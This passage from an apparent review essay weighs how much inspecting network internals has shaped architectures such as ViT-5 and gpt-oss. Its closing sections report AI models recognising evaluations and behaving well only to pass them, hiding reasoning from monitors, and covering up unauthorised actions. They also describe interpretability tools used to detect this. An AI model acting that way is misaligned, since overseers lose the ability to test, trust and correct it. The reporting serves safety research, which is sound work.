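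Confirming a small difference takes more runs than most papers report. If results have a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, and each design is run $k$ times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $0.2\sqrt{2/k}$. With three runs of each design, the standard error is 0.16, so a real difference of 0.2 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Eight runs of each reduce it to 0.1.

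These figures favour inspection if it leads a designer to try one well-chosen change instead of 20. But the advantage disappears if the designer uses the pictures to think of 20 variants and reports only the best. Designers should therefore report how many variants they tried, whatever method they used.

### No study meets this standard yet

No published study appears to have compared inspection with trial and error in network design. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues included a group without pictures, but their participants predicted activations instead of designing networks. Yuan and colleagues had an expert design a network with a visualisation tool, but had no comparable expert work without it. Wijaya ran different kinds of search repeatedly, with about the same number of attempts for each, but none used inspection. The claim that inspection beats trial and error therefore rests on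 individual cases, in which nobody knows what the same designers would have achieved without inspection.

AI agents would make the experiment much cheaper. Wijaya's 3,106 five-minute training runs took about 260 GPU hours. Five more searches of 100 runs each, with the agent also given activation maps and norms, would add about 42 GPU hours. This would test how well agents use such information, though people might use it differently. Studying faults that appear late in training, such as DINOv2's high-norm tokens, would also require longer runs.

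## How often inspection has changed the architectures people use

Nobody seems to have counted how many widely used architectures have a feature that came from inspection. One study used citations and a survey to measure the influence of interpretability research on language processing. A more direct check is to list the components of a recent model and find out why designers adopted each one.

### Citations and opinions in language research

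*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied how "interpretability and analysis" research has influenced the rest of natural language processing. This category includes any paper that aims to explain how language systems behave or work inside. It is much broader than inspection because it also covers studies that test a model's answers without looking at its internals.

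The researchers began with papers from the 2018 to 2023 meetings of ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. They added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, producing a graph of 185,384 papers. A classifier assigned topics to the added papers from their titles and abstracts. It was 78% and 88% accurate in two checks of how well it recognised interpretability work. Between March and June 2024, the researchers also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. They sorted 585 papers by theme by hand.

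Interpretability papers were cited often, mostly by papers in other areas. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. But other papers cited the influential ones mostly as background, and less often to credit a method they had used.

The best evidence of practical influence comes from Mosbach and colleagues, who examined 456 papers outside interpretability that draw heavily on one of the field's ten most cited papers, according to labels from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. More than 33% of them propose new methods, which Mosbach and colleagues present as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't improve models. Their examples are prompting methods that cite an analysis of the worked examples in prompts, and methods for reducing bias that cite datasets for measuring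 stereotypes. Neither kind of method is a new architecture. The 33% also isn't the share of all new methods that began with interpretability, because they selected papers that rely heavily on it.

The evidence is less favourable among the most successful papers. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability findings probably don't drive such papers, although the papers often cite them. The 50 include datasets and training methods as well as models, so this isn't a count of architectures either.

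Most survey respondents thought that progress in language processing from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower but still possible without interpretability. Respondents who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did. They may know its limits better, or the others may have read only the field's most successful papers.

Opinions also depended on the purpose. Among respondents, 72% called interpretability very important for work on bias, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning. For engineering large language models, the area closest to architecture design, 47% called it somewhat important and 31% called it unimportant, the least favourable result among the five areas surveyed. Still, 60% of respondents who didn't work on interpretability had taken research ideas from it, an influence that citation counts can easily miss.

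The study covers few of the design cases in earlier sections. None of its starting papers come from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, machine learning conferences where much architecture research appears, and none is later than 2023. Doctoral students made up 41% of survey respondents. Only five respondents were full professors, and one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. People who value interpretability may also have been more willing to answer. One respondent objected that the questions asked whether interpretability was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and resources.

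Citations can also miss inspection completely, because designers who plot their own network's activations and fix a fault may have no reason to cite an interpretability paper. These figures could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of inspection's influence on architectures.

### Where the components of two models came from

*ViT-5*, from February 2026, is an attempt to modernise the vision transformer of 2020 with components that language and vision models have adopted since. Its designers kept the basic structure and tested seven choices within it. Four of the components need a short explanation:

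- LayerScale multiplies the output of each attention layer and each small network by learned numbers that start close to zero. At first, each of them changes the tokens very little, which makes deep networks easier to train.
- RMSNorm, the rescaling step in Engram's gate, leaves out the mean subtraction of the older layer normalisation.
- Rotary position embedding (RoPE) turns each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position.
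- Query-key normalisation applies RMSNorm to every query and key before attention compares them.

RoPE makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. If $R_{\alpha}$ turns a pair of entries by the angle $\alpha$, a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ give

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

Suppose $\theta$ is 10 degrees and both vectors are (1, 0). The score is the cosine of 20 degrees, or 0.94, both at positions 3 and 5 and at positions 103 and 105. For images, the model applies the rotation to both rows and columns. It also keeps the ordinary position vectors, because distances alone don't determine where in the image a patch lies.

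Query-key normalisation limits the size of attention scores. In each head of the base model, queries and keys have 64 entries, and RMSNorm scales each vector to a length of √64, or 8. Their dot product is therefore at most 64. Attention divides this by 8, so no score can exceed 8 unless the model learns extra scaling.

The table gives the main reason for each choice and the ImageNet accuracy of the base model without it. The complete model scored 84.16%. A question mark means that *ViT-5* gives the reason, but other researchers introduced the component and may have had different reasons.

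| Choice in *ViT-5* | Reason for it | Type of reason | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerScale | More stable training of deep networks | Ablation (?) | 83.86% |
| RMSNorm | Slightly less computation, with no loss of accuracy | Ablation and computing cost (?) | 84.00% |
| GELU instead of SwiGLU, a gated alternative | SwiGLU worked badly with LayerScale | Ablation | 83.70% |
| RoPE | Relative positions, and images of different sizes | Theory, then testing (?) | 83.95% |
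| Register tokens | Bright spots in attention maps | Inspection | 84.02% |
| Query-key normalisation | Sudden jumps in the loss during training | Ablation, perhaps inspection (?) | 84.05% |
| No added constants (biases) in queries, keys and values | Consistency with the normalisation layers | Theory, then testing (?) | 84.12% |

Register tokens are the only component that clearly came from inspection. Query-key normalisation is a borderline case, because jumps in the loss are visible without looking inside a network, but tracing them to very large attention scores would have required plotting those scores.

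Even the registers, which came from inspection in 2023, needed theory and testing to become useful in this model. In their original form, they lowered the base model's accuracy from 84.02% to 83.90%, and they lowered the accuracy of the small and large models too. The designers reasoned that RoPE was rotating the patches but not the registers, which biased attention towards patches in certain positions. Rotating the registers as well, at a different frequency, raised accuracy to 84.16%.

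Known components can also interfere with one another, as SwiGLU and LayerScale did:

| | Without SwiGLU | With SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Without LayerScale | 83.86% | 83.94% |
| With LayerScale | 84.16% | 83.70% |

*ViT-5* attributes the drop to both components weakening some channels, so that together they leave too few active. It supports this explanation with accuracy and image quality scores, but a histogram of activations would be a more direct test.

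Most of the differences are small, and the scores are reported without their spread over repeated runs. Removing or changing any of the seven choices lowered accuracy at all three model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But those 21 comparisons share the same three complete models, so lucky runs of those three could have exaggerated every difference.

OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) is a useful language-model example because its weights are public and it contains a component linked to inspection. The table uses *ViT-5*'s list of components for the middle three rows, and the question marks keep the same meaning. The learned sink also has a question mark because its resemblance to earlier findings doesn't prove that those findings led to it.

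| Component of gpt-oss | Reason for it | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Work that can run in parallel, and short paths between distant words | Theory and hardware needs |
| RMSNorm | Slightly less computation, with no loss of accuracy | Ablation and computing cost (?) |
| RoPE | Scores that depend on the distance between tokens | Theory (?) |
| SwiGLU | Good results in language models | Ablation (?) |
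| Learned sink | Heads that put much of their attention on the first token | Inspection (?) |

Inspection accounts for one component in each model, a small addition to a design that people developed mainly for other reasons. The lists also omit larger choices that designers make partly to save computation, such as replacing most attention layers with linear ones. Gated attention and Mamba's selective updates would count only partly as results of inspection, since a broad search produced the gates and older recurrent networks shaped Mamba's updates.

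Choosing these two models probably makes inspection look more influential than it is. *ViT-5* compares its design with six earlier vision transformers, and only DINOv2 and DINOv3 have registers. Both come from Meta, which also did the original work on registers. According to *ViT-5*, the image encoders in SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL, two large vision-language models from 2025, still use essentially the 2020 design. Widely used models can therefore lack a component years after it was found to fix a well-documented fault.

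### Why few findings reach designers

Orgad and colleagues identify several barriers to replacing trial and error with interpretability, including researchers' incentives. Reviewers accept interpretability papers that offer only a new method, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Interpretability also has no agreed measure of success, whereas a new image classifier has to beat existing ones on a standard test.

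Even researchers who want to be practical often don't say how to use their findings. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also cite the 2024 citation study as evidence that most influence has been conceptual. This is partly a self-assessment, since Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers.

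Many studies examine small models on artificial tasks, such as predicting a single word, and their results may not carry over to large models. This seriously limits their use in architecture design because some faults, such as the deteriorating patch similarities in DINOv3, appear only in large networks.

Researchers also often fail to compare interpretability with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues point to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a language model's output better than interpretability methods did. In network design, the equivalent mistake would be to credit a diagnosis for a new layer without testing existing layers in the same place. Woo and colleagues ran such tests for ConvNeXt V2.

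Interpretability methods require specialist knowledge and, usually, access to a model's weights. These barriers matter less to the people who build a network, which may explain why several of the clearest cases, including registers and Gram anchoring, came from design teams rather than interpretability specialists. Those two teams used fairly simple tools, such as similarity maps and plots of vector lengths.

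Orgad and colleagues nevertheless expect interpretability to narrow the search, which would save labour and computation. They add that a success found by trial and error may not carry over to a larger model or a new task, and that an explanation of the success might help predict when it will. They acknowledge that practitioners need decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research lack such evidence.

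Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, are also optimistic. Their survey lists more than 200 papers on practical uses of interpretability in language models. They attribute most progress so far to larger models, more data and more computation, but argue that this approach is reaching its limits. The methods they survey mainly find the components responsible for a behaviour and adjust them. This can improve an existing model, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone choose the layers of a new one.

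### What interpretability research should aim for

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim at practical results, and which ones. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now chooses specific problems in AI safety and judges its methods by whether they help solve them.

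The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. During 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately these features reproduced the activations and how few were active. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given improvement meant in practice.

Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that probes using these features would cope better with data unlike their training data, but this was largely false. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing a task with a measurable result, where success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal, and using the simplest method that works.

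The same standard would suit network design. A separate score, like the segmentation score in the DINOv3 work, can show whether a change that makes the visualisations cleaner also improves the network.

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responded to the DeepMind team at a workshop by telling the history of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau holds that curiosity-driven research should continue because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful findings. A comment on the DeepMind team's post argues similarly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

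The design cases partly support both positions. Researchers discovered induction heads while trying to understand very small transformers, and Fu and colleagues later used the finding when they designed H3. A programme that funded only work with an immediate use might have missed it. But the work on registers began with a practical failure, which also provided a test of the repair. Orgad and colleagues take a middle position, wanting researchers to track what their findings make possible without requiring every project to be immediately useful.

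Some safety researchers object to using interpretability to improve performance. According to Orgad and colleagues, these researchers consider safety the only proper goal and treat performance gains as a "dual use" problem. An insight that makes models safer might also help companies build more powerful ones, possibly before anyone knows how to control them. Orgad and colleagues prefer to aim for both safety and performance.

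How serious this risk is depends partly on how often inspection improves architectures. If it rarely does, interpretability has probably added little to AI capabilities through this route. The risk would grow if inspection became as useful for design as its supporters hope, so evidence of that usefulness would be a reason both to use inspection and to worry about using it.

### What AI companies now want from interpretability

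Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work, mainly to improve AI safety. Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

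Lindsey wants better ways to monitor a model's internal activations directly, partly because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

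Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate misconduct by AI systems. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. Finding the cause often requires knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

In an earlier example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations linked to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The inspection exposed a fault in the evaluation but did not change the architecture.

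Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe another tool for such work. It uses two copies of a language model:

1. One copy receives an internal activation and describes it in words.
2. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

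In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the audit findings with other methods. A designer who used such descriptions to choose a new layer would also need to check them another way.

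None of these uses requires a new architecture. The closest link to network design is Lindsey's hope that interpretability will help predict how training affects a model's alignment. Developers could then change the training before a fault appeared and would judge the change mainly by whether the model behaved more safely.
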